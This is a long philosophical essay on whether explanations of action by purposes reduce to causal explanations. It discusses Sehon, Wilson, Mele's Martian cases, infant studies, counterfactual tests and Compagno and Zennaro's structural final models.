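Grigore objects that a steady outcome is not enough for compensation. A broken gauge shows the same figure whatever it measures, and some things stay at one temperature only because the weather never reaches them. Neither is responding to anything. With body temperature, we can say what makes the difference, since the cold causes the shivering. Collins accepted this, and said that without a causal link the match between threat and response would be a miracle or a coincidence. But he left open whether the wind causes the helmsman to turn the wheel, saying only that it prompts the helmsman to turn it and that he would not have done so if the wind had not shifted. Grigore replies that this assures us there is some connection without explaining what it is.

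Collins could agree that the wind causes the helmsman to act, by way of what he sees and feels. The harder question is what makes the helmsman ready to compensate. Collins borrowed Davidson's term "pro attitude" for this readiness, which he described as a disposition to do any of the many things that would bring about the outcome. When Ana finds the bakery closed, there is no outcome to explain her walk, so only her readiness to get bread is left to explain it. A causalist will say that this readiness is her desire for bread, and that it made her go.

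Thermostats also compensate, although nobody thinks they act. G. F. Schueler's distinction between functions and purposes may help explain the difference. On Grigore's account, we can work out a thing's function from its inner structure or its causal history, as an engineer could learn what a thermostat does by taking it apart. But we could not learn from the structure of a hand that its owner was moving it to turn on a light. That is true, but a causalist would look for the purpose in the whole person, including what the person wanted a moment earlier. Schueler's distinction counts against causalism only if the purpose cannot be found there either.

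### Directing a movement

George Wilson's account centres on the agent rather than the outcome. According to Speaks (2004), in *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, Wilson accepts that reasons can be called "causes" when the word means something like a rational ground, but denies that having a reason causes a movement in the sense used in the physical sciences. If Ana walks to the bakery because she wants bread, her desire gives the walk its objective. She walks *for the purpose of satisfying* the desire, and Wilson thinks this relation between the walk and the desire can do the explaining that Davidson assigned to causation.

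Speaks points out that Davidson could accept all of this and still analyse "for the purpose of" in causal terms. But Speaks finds a better answer in what Wilson says about the intention with which someone acts. Ana intends *of these very steps* that they take her to buy bread, and she consciously directs them there. Her intention is already linked to these steps because it is about them. Her desire for bread and her belief about where to get it, by contrast, are general. She could have both while walking past the bakery for some other reason, which is why Davidson needed a cause to link them to a particular walk.

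Speaks doubts that every intentional action has an objective, since people do some things for their own sake. Wilson might reply that when Ana hums, she intends those very sounds to be a tune. Explaining what "directing" means is harder, because Wilson cannot define it by beliefs and desires without becoming a causalist, and Speaks thinks the analysis cannot comfortably stop there. A causalist would say that Ana directs her steps when her intention guides them, and that guiding is a way of causing.

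Carl Ginet holds a similar view, on which Ana walks in order to buy bread if, while walking, she intends by that walk to buy bread. Barry offers a counterexample to both views. Marti has decided to stop seeing Evan, a powerful hypnotist. He hypnotizes her into wanting to impress him and believing that hockey tickets would do it. As she puts her money on the counter, she intends by that movement to impress Evan. Barry says she does not buy the tickets intentionally, and that we have to look at where her intention came from to see why.

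This example seems to be about freedom, not purposes. Marti knows she is buying tickets and what she is buying them for, and she would go to another counter if this one closed. Evan has taken away her say in what she wants, but she is still acting for an end.

### Why did Telemachus go to Sparta?

Scott Sehon does not try to define what it is to direct behaviour at a goal. He thinks that there may be no definition, just as there may be none of what it is for one event to cause another. Instead he describes how we find out what someone's goals are. Walden discusses his method in *Teleological Realism*, a review of Sehon's 2005 book of the same name. We start with a reasonable theory of the person's beliefs, desires and circumstances, and then apply two rules:

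1. Look for a goal to which the behaviour is as appropriate as possible.
2. Look for the most valuable goal at which the person could be directing the behaviour.

Walden applies the rules to Telemachus, who travels to Sparta in Homer's *Odyssey* while his father, Odysseus, is missing. Telemachus believes that Menelaus, who lives there, was the last person to see Odysseus. He wants his father back because his mother's suitors have overrun the palace and only Odysseus is strong enough to restore order. He might have gone to Sparta to find his father, but he might also have gone for a feast without the suitors, a rest from the palace, or a ride in a splendid chariot.

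The first rule excludes goals that the journey would not serve, such as keeping an eye on the suitors. But the journey would serve all four of the others. The second rule selects finding his father, because this matters far more to Telemachus than a feast or a chariot. (People do sometimes act for the less valuable of two goals, and Sehon also asks what the person would have done if the circumstances had been different.)

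Sehon uses the same ideas to decide which things have goals. He thinks an agent's behaviour has to make sense, at least roughly, as a way of reaching something the agent values. A causal explanation is enough for a heat-seeking missile or a plant that turns to the sun, though both seem to have goals. He says the same of a wasp, which probably has no system of values. A cat has a stronger claim to having goals, since we can see what is valuable from its point of view, such as being fed or let out.

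Sehon accepts that this makes action a matter of degree. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book of his, he holds that the less sense behaviour makes in light of the agent's plans and goals, the less of an action it is. Oddly, this implies that someone who lights a cigarette against their better judgement is acting less than someone who lights one happily.

Walden complains that we can use the rules to discover goals but not to learn what goals are. If goals are future states of affairs, Scotus's dilemma applies to them. If having a goal is only a matter of what an ideal interpreter would say, the theory hardly deserves the name "realism". Sehon could answer that the rules are evidence for goals, much as a doctor's tests are evidence for an illness. Walden also won't accept directedness as basic. He thinks we accept causation without an analysis because we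 can't do without it, and that newly proposed notions should not get the same treatment. But purposes are not newly proposed, since people were already explaining one another's journeys by them in Homer's time.

His other complaint is that explanations by goals may really be causal explanations. "He went because he wanted to find his father" and "he went in order to find his father" are nearly interchangeable, so the second seems to add nothing. But wanting something is different from having it as the goal of an action. Ana wants to see her friend, but seeing her is not the goal of her walk. Besides, if the two sentences about Telemachus do mean the same, the first may really be an explanation by goals.

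### Martians and the ladder

Alfred Mele's best-known objection to this approach concerns a man called Norm, who is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his intention from his mind, paralyse him, and use electrical jolts to move his limbs up the ladder exactly as he had planned. They would release him if they saw that he was about to change his mind. His movements suit his goals, so Sehon's rules imply that he is climbing in order to get his hat. But Mele thinks that Norm is not acting at all, because the Martians are moving him.

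Sehon replies that Norm *is* acting, because if Norm had been about to shoot someone and the Martians had squeezed his finger on the trigger, we would hold him fully responsible. The reviewer answers that we would blame him for squeezing the trigger only if we already thought he had squeezed it.

Sehon also compares Norm with Jane, who has a paralysed finger. Doctors put a device in the finger and another in her brain that detects when she is about to move it. A computer then makes the finger move just as she planned. Sehon thinks we would treat these movements like her other actions. The reviewer disagrees, at least about a patient whose whole body works this way, and says that the computer makes her hand rise.

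Sehon seems right about Jane, whose devices do the work of a damaged nerve. But the Martians, unlike a nerve, have ends of their own, and each time they *decide* to do what Norm has in mind. The movements are appropriate to the Martians' goals as well as to his, and Sehon's rules do not determine whose actions they are.

In a second version, the Martians make Norm climb before he has any desire to. Sehon agrees that Norm is not acting here, because Norm would be amazed to find himself on a ladder, and his amazement would make no sense if climbing were his goal. The reviewer replies that people are sometimes surprised by what they do on purpose, as when someone deep in thought finds himself in the kitchen and realises that the smell of cookies drew him there.

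In a third version, Norm wants both to climb the ladder and to clean the garage, and the Martians move him up the ladder before he has decided which to do. The reviewer thinks Sehon must now say that Norm is acting, since the climb serves something he wants. But it is hard to see how merely having a desire could turn the second case into an action when the Martians do the same thing in both. Sehon could say that Norm would still be amazed, because he had not yet made up his mind. That sounds right, but then Norm's knowledge of what he is doing, rather than his goals, separates action from manipulation.

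Mele's cases suggest that acting for an end requires the movement to come from the agent, which is a condition about causes, but they do not show that the end itself can be reduced to causes. The first case is also difficult for causalists. Norm's intention does cause his legs to climb, by way of the Martians, so causalists have to explain why this is the wrong way for an intention to cause movement.

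### The circle that jumps over nothing

Sehon presents his theory as an account of common-sense psychology, people's everyday understanding of one another. Walden thinks that this understanding is probably causal, because children give causal explanations of all sorts of things from a very young age. Psychologists have tested how infants understand actions by measuring how long they look. Infants look less and less at a repeated scene, then look longer at something they did not expect.

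*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely et al., 1995) reports an experiment in which one-year-olds watched an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large one. The barrier was then removed, and the small circle either made the same jump or went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new. Infants who had first watched the circle jump with no barrier did not show this difference. So the first group seem to have taken the jump as a means of reaching the large circle and to have expected the small circle to stop jumping once the barrier was gone.

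Later experiments have found similar results. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review of this research, reports evidence of such expectations about the jumping circle in infants as young as nine months. Six- to eight-month-olds looked longer at an inefficient reach than at a physically impossible one, in which an arm snaked round an obstacle. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 one-year-olds watched a figure approach an object after a helper had cleared its path. They looked for 17.3 seconds on average when the figure took an unnecessary detour, and less when it went straight to the object. The times varied widely between infants, but the statistical evidence for the difference was strong.

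Gergely and Csibra (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, distinguish two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road, "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side." They argue that one-year-olds understand actions only in the first way. To expect the circle to go straight, an infant must connect its movement with an outcome and with the barrier, but need not think that the circle wants anything.

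If Gergely and Csibra are right, people can see behaviour as being for an end before they think of desires as causes, which is a good reply to Walden's point about children. But Gergely and Csibra also think that children later extend this understanding into one in which mental states cause actions. The common-sense psychology of adults, which Sehon is describing, would then be causal. And the shapes that the infants watched on a screen had no ends, so the experiments are evidence of how readily people see purposes, not of whether purposes reduce to causes.

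### Ends that nobody has in mind

Huoranszki, citing Gergely and Csibra's work, goes further than Sehon or Wilson, who reject mental causes but still explain what people do by what they want, believe or intend. Huoranszki thinks that behaviour can be for an end that nobody represents. He holds that a spider spinning a web acts intentionally, and he finds it incredible that spiders have desires and intentions that cause them to spin. Sehon would probably agree that spiders have no such states, but would conclude that they have no goals. A causalist might credit the spider with something simpler than a desire, such as a state of its nervous system that tracks which threads are missing.

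Huoranszki starts from Aristotle's creditor, who got his money back at the market by accident, because he had not gone there to get it. He suggests that behaviour is intentional when it is not an accident in this sense. Suppose a patient hopes that his leg will go up when the doctor tests his reflexes. The doctor taps his knee and the leg goes up. The patient got what he wanted, but he did not raise his leg in order to get it. Likewise, someone who intentionally buys a lottery ticket can't intentionally win the lottery, however much they want to.

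Actions can also have ends without consisting in control of one's body. A woman on an aeroplane is intentionally flying to her destination even though she is sitting still and cannot influence where the plane lands. Socrates intentionally stayed in Athens after his trial, though staying is not a movement. Huoranszki concludes that acting intentionally depends on taking part in a process with an end, not on causing one's body to move.

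The woman on the plane is a good counterexample to theories that tie action to bodily movement. But if kidnappers had put a man in the next seat, he would sit just as still on the same flight without flying anywhere intentionally. The process has the same destination for both passengers, so the difference must be that only the woman is taking part in it *in order to* get there. The natural explanation is what she had in mind when she boarded. Huoranszki replies that people need an aim in mind to control what they do consciously, but that this is not what makes their behaviour intentional. That is easier to believe of the spider, which sits in its own web, than of two passengers who differ only in what they have in mind and how they came to be there.

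### Is sweating an action?

A theory that doesn't appeal to mental states also needs another way to distinguish actions from the other things a body does for an end. A runner's heart pumps to supply her cells with oxygen, and she sweats to cool down, but neither is an intentional action. Huoranszki answers that whenever people do something intentionally they also *try* to do it, and nobody tries to sweat in order to cool down.

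Huoranszki thinks that Ana tries to open the door even when she simply opens it, and that saying so sounds strange only because we do not bother to mention it. Similarly, if Socrates is sitting on his bed, then he *can* sit on his bed, but nobody would say so unless there had been some doubt. Trying does not reintroduce mental causes, since on his view it is normally the visible action itself, not an earlier inner act. People try to do something, he says, when they do everything they can in the circumstances for the sake of doing it.

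"Everything they can" is too strong, since someone who looks for their keys in one drawer and gives up has still tried to find them. A more serious problem is that the definition seems to fit sweating, because the runner's body does what it can, in the circumstances, for the sake of cooling down. Huoranszki would say that the body does this and the runner does not. That is true, but his account of trying was meant to explain that distinction.

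He could treat trying as basic, as Sehon treats directing. This would be consistent, but his theory would then rest on two unexplained ideas, ends and trying, and trying would be what makes something an action. New cases would also be hard to decide. We may accept that a spider tries to mend its web, but we would have no way to settle whether a plant tries to reach the light or only grows towards it.

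### The beggar and the friend across the street

Sehon's main argument against causalism starts from his expectation that physiology will give a complete causal history of every bodily movement. If beliefs and desires also caused movements, they would have to be brain states, and he argues that they are not. He concludes that they explain behaviour in some other way. He admits that, on this view, nothing in physical science explains why people so reliably act in ways that suit their goals, and he accepts this as a brute fact.

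Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, agrees that explanations by reasons do not reduce to physical science, but thinks Sehon is wrong to treat them all as teleological and to deny that they are causal. People often act for reasons that are not goals. Stoutland waves at a friend across the street because the friend waved first, and he comforts a child because she has fallen off her bicycle. In both cases he is responding to something that has happened, not aiming at something further. "He was waving" tells us what he intended by moving his arm, but it only describes the action. We explain the action when we add that his friend had waved.

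Sehon would say that we do not understand the wave until we know what Stoutland was trying to do, perhaps return a greeting. An action can have an end and also be a response, so both explanations can be right. Anscombe's avenger kills *because* of his brother's death, but it is revenge only if he also means to do harm.

Stoutland then argues that these explanations are causal in a broader sense than the one physicists use. Suppose Klaus gives money to a beggar because she is poor. Stoutland follows Anscombe in holding that an effect is what comes from its cause, and that no law has to connect them. Klaus's action came from his reason, and without it he would not have given anything. He might walk past the next beggar, even in the same circumstances, and the explanation would still be true. So there can be mental or everyday causes that are not part of physical science, and Sehon's argument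 does not rule them out.

One might object that the same movement cannot have two complete causal explanations, one from neuroscience and one from Klaus's reasons. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim defended a principle of this kind. Stoutland replies that we always explain things under a description. If a man jumps out of a window, gravity explains why a heavy object fell but not why somebody jumped. Similarly, neuroscience could explain the movement of Klaus's arm without explaining why he gave the gift.

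This reply works well against the claim that the two explanations compete. But Stoutland also thinks that reasons are states of affairs, not states of mind, and this is difficult to combine with his view that they produce actions. As he notes, the woman may be rich and only pretending to beg. Klaus then acts just as before, but her poverty cannot have produced anything, because she is not poor. Klaus's *taking* her to be poor produced the gift. Buridan would have made the same point, and Davidson would have said that a belief caused the action.

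### Romeo and the iron filings

In *The Case for Pluralism About Teleological Explanation*, Nahas (2025) argues that we should accept both causal and non-causal explanations by purposes, because they explain different aspects of the same behaviour. Nahas's doctoral thesis, *Organisms as Agents* (2025), describes the non-causal kind using a contrast from William James. Iron filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in between, whereas Romeo finds another way round a wall that separates him from Juliet.

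Following the philosopher of biology Denis Walsh, Nahas says that a cause explains its effect by producing it, while a goal explains a means by requiring it. If Ana turns left at the roadworks, a causal explanation might describe how she saw the barrier and how signals from her brain moved her legs. An explanation by her goal shows why she needed to turn left to reach the bakery. It also implies that turning right would have been a mistake, which the causal explanation does not. The two explanations answer different questions, so they do not compete.

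Nahas also criticises one attempt to derive goals from causes. On this theory, a living thing has goals because its activity helps to keep it in existence, as the beating of a heart does. Its only goal could then be to go on existing. But people also smoke, whistle and wave to waiters, and they don't do these things in order to go on existing. Some defenders of the theory say that habits also keep themselves going, because each performance helps to make the next one possible. Nahas points out that, on this view, people would wave to a waiter so that they can wave again, rather than to get his attention.

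One example in the thesis shows that an explanation can be non-causal without involving a purpose. Many species have about as many males as females. The biologist R. A. Fisher explained this by pointing out that whenever one sex becomes rarer, parents who produce more of it have an advantage, so the numbers return to balance. His explanation doesn't describe the particular births that led to the balance, and it would hold whatever the starting numbers. It also doesn't depend on anyone aiming at equal numbers.

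The balance still depends entirely on particular births and matings, and a causalist could say the same about Ana. It may be true and informative that her goal required her to turn left, and we may be unable to learn this from any description of her nerves. But her having that goal could still depend entirely on causes, including her desire for bread. Explanations by purposes would then be irreducible, as non-causalists say, even though only efficient causes made them true.

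## What settles which purpose an agent acted for?

Ana wants bread and would also like to see her friend, but she walks to the bakery only for bread. Davidson challenged non-causalists to say what makes this true, if not that her desire for bread caused her to walk. Sehon's answer, that she directed the walk at buying bread, seems too close to the fact it is meant to explain. Some non-causalists have tried to say more by asking what Ana would have done if things had been different.

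### Mary's asparagus

In 2016, Löhrer and Sehon answered Davidson using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. In their example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary eats some asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. Suppose she would not have eaten it if it had been unhealthy, but would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious. Then she ate it for her health and not for the taste.

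According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Sehon's later book, *Free Will and Action Explanation*, an agent who acts for a goal would have behaved differently if reaching the goal had required it. Löhrer, for example, describes going to a café to meet his friends. If he had needed to go to the cinema to meet them, he would have gone there instead. Someone who went to the café only for the coffee would not have gone to the cinema to meet them.

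In the asparagus case, we imagine that an action no longer has a certain result and ask whether Mary would still do it. In the café case, we imagine that a different action has the result and ask whether Löhrer would do that instead. By both tests, Ana walked to the bakery to get bread. She would have stayed at home if the bakery had sold only cakes, and she would have gone to another shop if bread had been sold there instead. She would still have walked to the bakery if her friend had moved to another street. The tests hold only other things being equal, since Mary might eat unhealthy asparagus to be polite to her host.

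### What makes the counterfactuals true?

A causalist can accept all these counterfactuals and ask why they are true. Just as something about sugar makes it true that it would dissolve in water, something about Mary should make it true that she would have refused the asparagus had it been unhealthy. The obvious candidate is that her concern for her health moved her to eat it.

In *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, Fritts discusses an objection of this kind by Sarah Paul. Paul said that counterfactuals may imply that someone acted for a certain reason but cannot be what makes it so. In her view, we expect some counterfactuals to hold and not others because we assume a causal process lies behind them.

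Fritts, like Thompson, holds roughly that we explain an action by the larger activity it belongs to. In her example, a shopper buys eggs while engaged in three projects that need them: omelettes for dinner, an Easter egg hunt and an experiment for a philosophy paper. If she would put the eggs back were her partner to phone and ask for a different dinner, that is a sign that she is buying them only for the omelettes. Fritts replies to Paul that philosophers have explained what makes counterfactuals true without mentioning causes. According to Robert Stalnaker, "if A, then B" is true when B holds in the nearest possible world in which A holds. David Lewis judged nearness by how well the facts of two worlds match and how much one world violates the other's laws of nature.

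This tells us what it takes for a counterfactual to be true, but not why a particular one is true of Mary. In the nearest world where the asparagus is unhealthy, she leaves it on her plate, but we still want to know what about her in *our* world explains this. Lewis's account is also awkward for a non-causalist to rely on, because he analysed causation itself in terms of counterfactuals. Capraru points out that people generally would not act as they do without the reasons they have, so on theories like Lewis's their reasons look like causes. Fritts answers a related objection by saying that Davidson meant by a cause something that *produces* its effect, not just something that makes a difference to it. This is a fair reading of Davidson, but other causalists could accept the weaker notion.

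A non-causalist could fall back on Löhrer's view that the direction of an action is a basic fact. But then the counterfactuals are only evidence of Mary's purpose and do not determine it.

### Interventions

Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, make the counterfactual idea exact. They adapt structural causal models, which researchers in statistics and artificial intelligence use to study causes. Such a model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from its direct causes in the model and from influences outside it. For example, the temperature of a room may depend on the weather and on whether the heater is on.

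An ordinary intervention sets one variable to a fixed value, cuts it off from its usual causes and leaves the rules for the other variables unchanged. To find out whether the heater warms the room, a researcher can switch it on regardless of the weather and see whether the temperature changes.

This leaves out why anyone would want to switch the heater on. Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, starts from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's idea that to act is to make something true that would not otherwise have come true. Compagno and Zennaro build this idea into what they call an intentional intervention:

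1. The original model describes what would have happened if the agent had not intervened.
2. A copy of the model describes what actually happens. The outside influences, such as the weather, are the same in both.
3. In the copy, the agent takes control of one variable, X, and cuts it off from its usual causes.
4. The agent sets X by a rule that depends on an effect of X, called Y. The rule uses the value that Y would have had in the original model.

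In symbols, X\* = f(Y), where X\* is the copy of X, f is the agent's rule, and Y is what the agent aims to affect. Compagno and Zennaro call the two linked models a structural final model, after final causes. They assume that the agent knows which variables affect which, and that outside conditions do not change much while the agent acts.

### Has somebody turned on the heater?

Their first example is a house in which the weather and the heater both affect the temperature, but the weather does not affect the heater. The table gives their four observations. The third column, which is not part of the data, shows what the room would have been like if nobody had touched the heater and it had stayed off.

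| Row | Weather | Room without the agent | Heater | Actual room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cold | cold | on | warm |
| 2 | cold | cold | on | warm |
| 3 | warm | warm | off | warm |
| 4 | cold | cold | on | warm |

The heater is on exactly when the weather is cold, although the weather has no effect on heaters. The two match because the agent's rule is to turn the heater on if and only if the room would be cold without it. In rows 1, 2 and 4 the room would have been cold, so the heater goes on and warms it. In row 3 the room would have been warm, so the heater stays off.

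Four rows could match by luck, so Compagno and Zennaro also simulated 10,000 observations. Weather and heater were related only when an agent was present. They conclude that an unexpected match of this kind can be a sign that someone has intervened, provided the causal model is right. If it is wrong, the match may come from a link between weather and heater that the researcher missed. Some agents would leave no such sign, such as one who set the heater at random.

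The rule works less well in the simulation than in the table. In the simulation, the heater comes on by itself half the time. On a cold day when it would have come on by itself, the room would have been warm without the agent, so an agent following the rule turns the heater off and the room goes cold. A sensible person would ask what the room would be like with the heater off, not what it would be like without her.

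The model avoids Scotus's problem about ends that do not yet exist, because the agent responds to the temperature the room would have had, not to the warmth the heater will produce. But in rows 1, 2 and 4 the room never had that temperature, and a temperature that never occurs cannot make anyone press a switch. She must be moved by her estimate of it. Compagno and Zennaro accept that someone who estimated wrongly would turn the heater on unnecessarily, but they set such cases aside by assuming that the agent makes no mistakes.

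### Pleasure and lung damage

Their second example separates an aim from a side effect. Smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, and an ordinary causal model represents both in the same way. In the final model, the smoker's rule depends on pleasure, not damage. So we can find the aim by changing each effect in turn and seeing whether people still smoke.

In a simulation by Compagno and Zennaro, fixing the damage at zero didn't change the amount of smoking, but fixing the pleasure at zero did. Their equations imply that the simulated person smokes about 60 per cent of the time, but never when the pleasure is fixed at zero.

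However, the simulated person smokes whenever the level of pleasure would be high enough, whether or not smoking is what raises it. If we fixed the pleasure at a high level, this person would smoke all the time. A real smoker who wanted only pleasure would not need a cigarette if they would feel just as good without one. So the experiment shows that smoking depends on pleasure, which is not quite the same as smoking *for* pleasure.

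Compagno's earlier paper suggests what is missing. To find out whether people light fires for heat or for light, it proposes watching whether they light them in rooms that are already warm, and in rooms that are already bright. If we combine this with the smoking test, an aim has to meet two conditions:

- The agent would not act if the action did not bring the result about.
- The agent would not act if the result were going to come about anyway.

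Getting bread meets both conditions, since Ana would stay at home if the bakery had none or if she already had a loaf in her kitchen. Some aims need a careful description. If a climber goes up a mountain on foot although a cable car would take her to the top, her aim is to climb to the summit and not just to be there.

### Open roads and receipts

People's decisions depend on many things that are not their aims. Ana would not set out if the road to the bakery were closed, but she does not walk there in order for the road to be open. Compagno and Zennaro's definition does not count the open road as her aim, because it requires an aim to be an effect of what the agent controls, and her walk does not cause the road to be open.

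Other conditions *are* effects of the action. Suppose Ana will go to the dentist only if she gets a receipt, because otherwise her insurer won't pay. The receipt is an effect of her visit. But if the dentist were going to post her one whether or not she came, she would still go, because of her tooth. The receipt therefore fails the second condition.

Whether people smoke can also depend on how bad the lung damage is, since most smokers would stop if the next cigarette were certain to kill them. But the damage fails the first condition, because they would happily smoke if smoking did no damage. A test for dependence alone would count the damage as an aim.

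### Two purposes at once

Now suppose Ana goes both for bread and to see her friend, and either purpose would have been enough. If there were no bread, she would still go, and if her friend were away, she would still go. So neither purpose meets the first condition, although she acts for both.

Theories that define causes by counterfactuals have the same difficulty. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe two neurons that fire together, when either alone would have excited a third. The usual solution is to suppose that one of the two had not fired, and then ask whether the third neuron depends on the other. In the same way, Ana's walk depends on the bread if we suppose that her friend is away, and on the friend if we suppose that there is no bread.

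But this solution implies that agents act for more purposes than they do. Suppose Ana goes only for bread, but would have gone to see her friend if there had been no bread. Then all these counterfactuals are the same as if she had gone both for bread and to see her friend.

Capraru gives a case of this kind. A shopper goes to the supermarket on a Thursday, and his only reason for going is that avocados are 30 per cent off. He is also running out of Greek yogurt, but he never thinks of it. If the offer had been cancelled, he would have looked at his checklist, noticed the yogurt and gone anyway.

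Fritts had discussed a simpler case, in which an agent visits an egg stand because of a crush on the person who runs it, but would otherwise have gone to buy eggs for omelettes. She replies that in the *nearest* world where the crush is not at the stand, omelettes are still only a possible reason and not an actual one, so the agent stays at home. But we can identify that world as the nearest only if we already know that omelettes are not the agent's actual reason, which is what we were supposed to learn from the counterfactuals.

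It is more useful to ask what people would do after they set out. If the yogurt shelf were empty, a shopper who had come for both avocados and yogurt would ask an assistant or try another shop, while one who had come only for avocados would not notice. If Ana had come both to buy bread and to see her friend, she would ring her friend's bell before going home. Collins called this compensation, and it usually distinguishes a purpose from a reason that the person merely had.

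Löhrer accepts that in rare cases all the evidence, including the counterfactuals, could fit two purposes equally well. He points out that a causalist could not tell which purpose the agent acted for either, though a causalist can still say what would make it one rather than the other.

### Effects that always come together

We can know that most smokers would prefer a harmless cigarette even if nobody has made one. But with some pairs of results, we can't even imagine one without the other. If Ana wins a game of chess against her nephew, he loses it, and neither is possible without the other. So no counterfactual of the kinds we have considered can show whether she played to win or to make him lose.

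Perhaps winning a game and making one's opponent lose are the same aim under two descriptions. Still, Ana might want to win and be sorry that her opponent has to lose, whereas someone else might play for the sake of the opponent's defeat. The two players could make the same moves in every situation. If their ends differ, the difference lies in how each of them thinks of the result, as when Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta but not to marry his mother.

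### Mistaken beliefs

When the bakery is closed, Ana's walk there does not get her any bread, so an accurate causal model of her morning does not include bread as an effect of the walk. Compagno and Zennaro define an aim as one of the action's effects, so on their definition she cannot be walking there for bread. They exclude such cases by assuming that agents know how the world works, and hope that later versions can drop this assumption.

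Compagno says that if someone performed a magical rite to stay healthy, the intention would not be observable, because the rite has no effect. This seems too strong. We might notice that people perform the rite only when they are afraid of falling ill, and that they change it when someone tells them they have been doing it wrong. But we could not represent health as the aim of the rite in an accurate causal model.

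The natural remedy is to appeal to the agent's own beliefs about what causes what. On this view, Ana walks to get bread because she thinks walking will get her some and would not go if she thought otherwise. This fits the cases of the closed bakery, the magical rite, and Oedipus, who did not know who Jocasta was. But it makes Ana's purpose depend on her beliefs, which causalists say are among the causes of her walk.

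### Can we infer purposes without reducing them?

Compagno gives two arguments that causal reasoning cannot answer questions about purposes. The first is that causes come before their effects, whereas when an agent acts for an end, the effect seems to influence the cause. But for a causalist, the influence comes from the agent's desire for that end, which exists before the action.

The second argument is that an intention cannot be a cause, because a cause brings about all its effects and an intention picks out only some of them. This confuses what a desire brings about with what it is a desire for. A smoker's desire for pleasure may cause lung damage by leading them to smoke, but it is not a desire for lung damage.

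Compagno and Zennaro have a more technical reason for not treating an intention as one more variable. If the temperature affects the intention, the intention affects the heater, and the heater affects the temperature, then the model contains a loop. They note that distinguishing earlier temperatures from later ones removes the loop, but this requires observations at several times and, they think, blurs the line between the heating system and the person using it. These are good reasons to prefer their model for some purposes, but they do not show that intentions are not causes.

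The structural final model does improve on some simpler causal models. One such model would explain the four rows of data by the effect of cold weather, which makes people turn on heaters. If someone insulated the house so well that it stayed warm in winter, that model would wrongly predict that the heater would still go on, while a model that includes the agent's aim would correctly predict that it would stay off. But an ordinary causal model with a variable for how warm the agent *expects* the room to be would also predict this correctly. A structural final model is itself a structural causal model, with extra variables for what would have happened.

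The model shows how we can infer people's purposes from what they do, but not that purposes are irreducible. Sehon could read the agent's rule as describing where she directs her behaviour, and Davidson could read it as describing what her desires and beliefs cause her to do. The rule also applies to things that aren't agents. If the house had a thermostat, the four rows would be the same. Compagno grants that we could describe a thermostat in this way, and that researchers have to decide for themselves whether something is an action before they look for its aim.

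## Do human purposes depend on purposes in nature?

A thermostat can control a heater by the same rule as a person. Perhaps, then, both have ends, and human purposes are a complicated case of something common in nature. Aristotle also placed human ends in a wider class, though his examples were teeth and swallows' nests. Modern philosophers have looked for ends in feedback, natural selection and the powers of physical things. Others think ends exist only where there are minds, and a few think nothing has ends, not even people.

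### Steering by error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device failed, but Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, says it led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between how things are and a goal.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense. A clock isn't, although someone made it for a purpose, because its hands do not move towards any final condition.

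Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal keeps correcting the movement. People lifting a glass of water choose a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions. Patients with a damaged cerebellum overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again until the water spills. A machine with badly adjusted feedback misses its target in the same way. A snake strikes too fast to correct its movement on the way, so its strike is purposeful but not teleological.

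This definition doesn't require the future to act on the past, because the signals that steer the torpedo reach it before it hits the ship. But the signals have to come from the goal, and sometimes the goal doesn't exist. When Ana walks to a bakery for bread and it has none, no signals from bread steer her there. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. We would say the cat is after a mouse, but it might crouch the same way if it were after a bird.

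One could reply that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out, but this kind of test can give the wrong goal. Scheffler also described a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. In Tugby's *Teleology* (2024), a Cambridge University Press survey, the dog's goal is to get out, but it is freezing outside, so if the door opened the dog would feel the cold and stay. We could add "provided that its goal did not change", but then we would be using the idea of a goal to define goals.

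Impossible goals are harder still. Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. Squaring the circle was certainly Hobbes's end, yet there was never anything from which he could have received a signal, and it makes little sense to ask what he would have done if there had been.

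Frederick Adams proposed that the signals come from a representation of the goal inside the system, as the position of a thermostat's dial represents a temperature. This would cover Hobbes, who had an idea of what he was trying to construct. But a dial seems to represent a temperature only because people read it that way. If representing something requires a mind, feedback explains how Hobbes corrected his drawings, but not how he came to have the end they served.

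On the feedback account, too many things may also have goals. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it. Ernest Nagel excluded such cases by requiring that a system's parts be able to vary independently. A steam engine's speed and the position of its governor's arms affect each other only because someone has connected them, whereas the laws of motion fix the forces on the ball together. Another answer is that the ball does have a goal, but to a very small degree.

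### Behaviour that occurs because of what it leads to

Larry Wright proposed a definition that looks at why behaviour occurs instead of how something steers it. Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, quotes his 1976 version. Something does B for the sake of G if and only if:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

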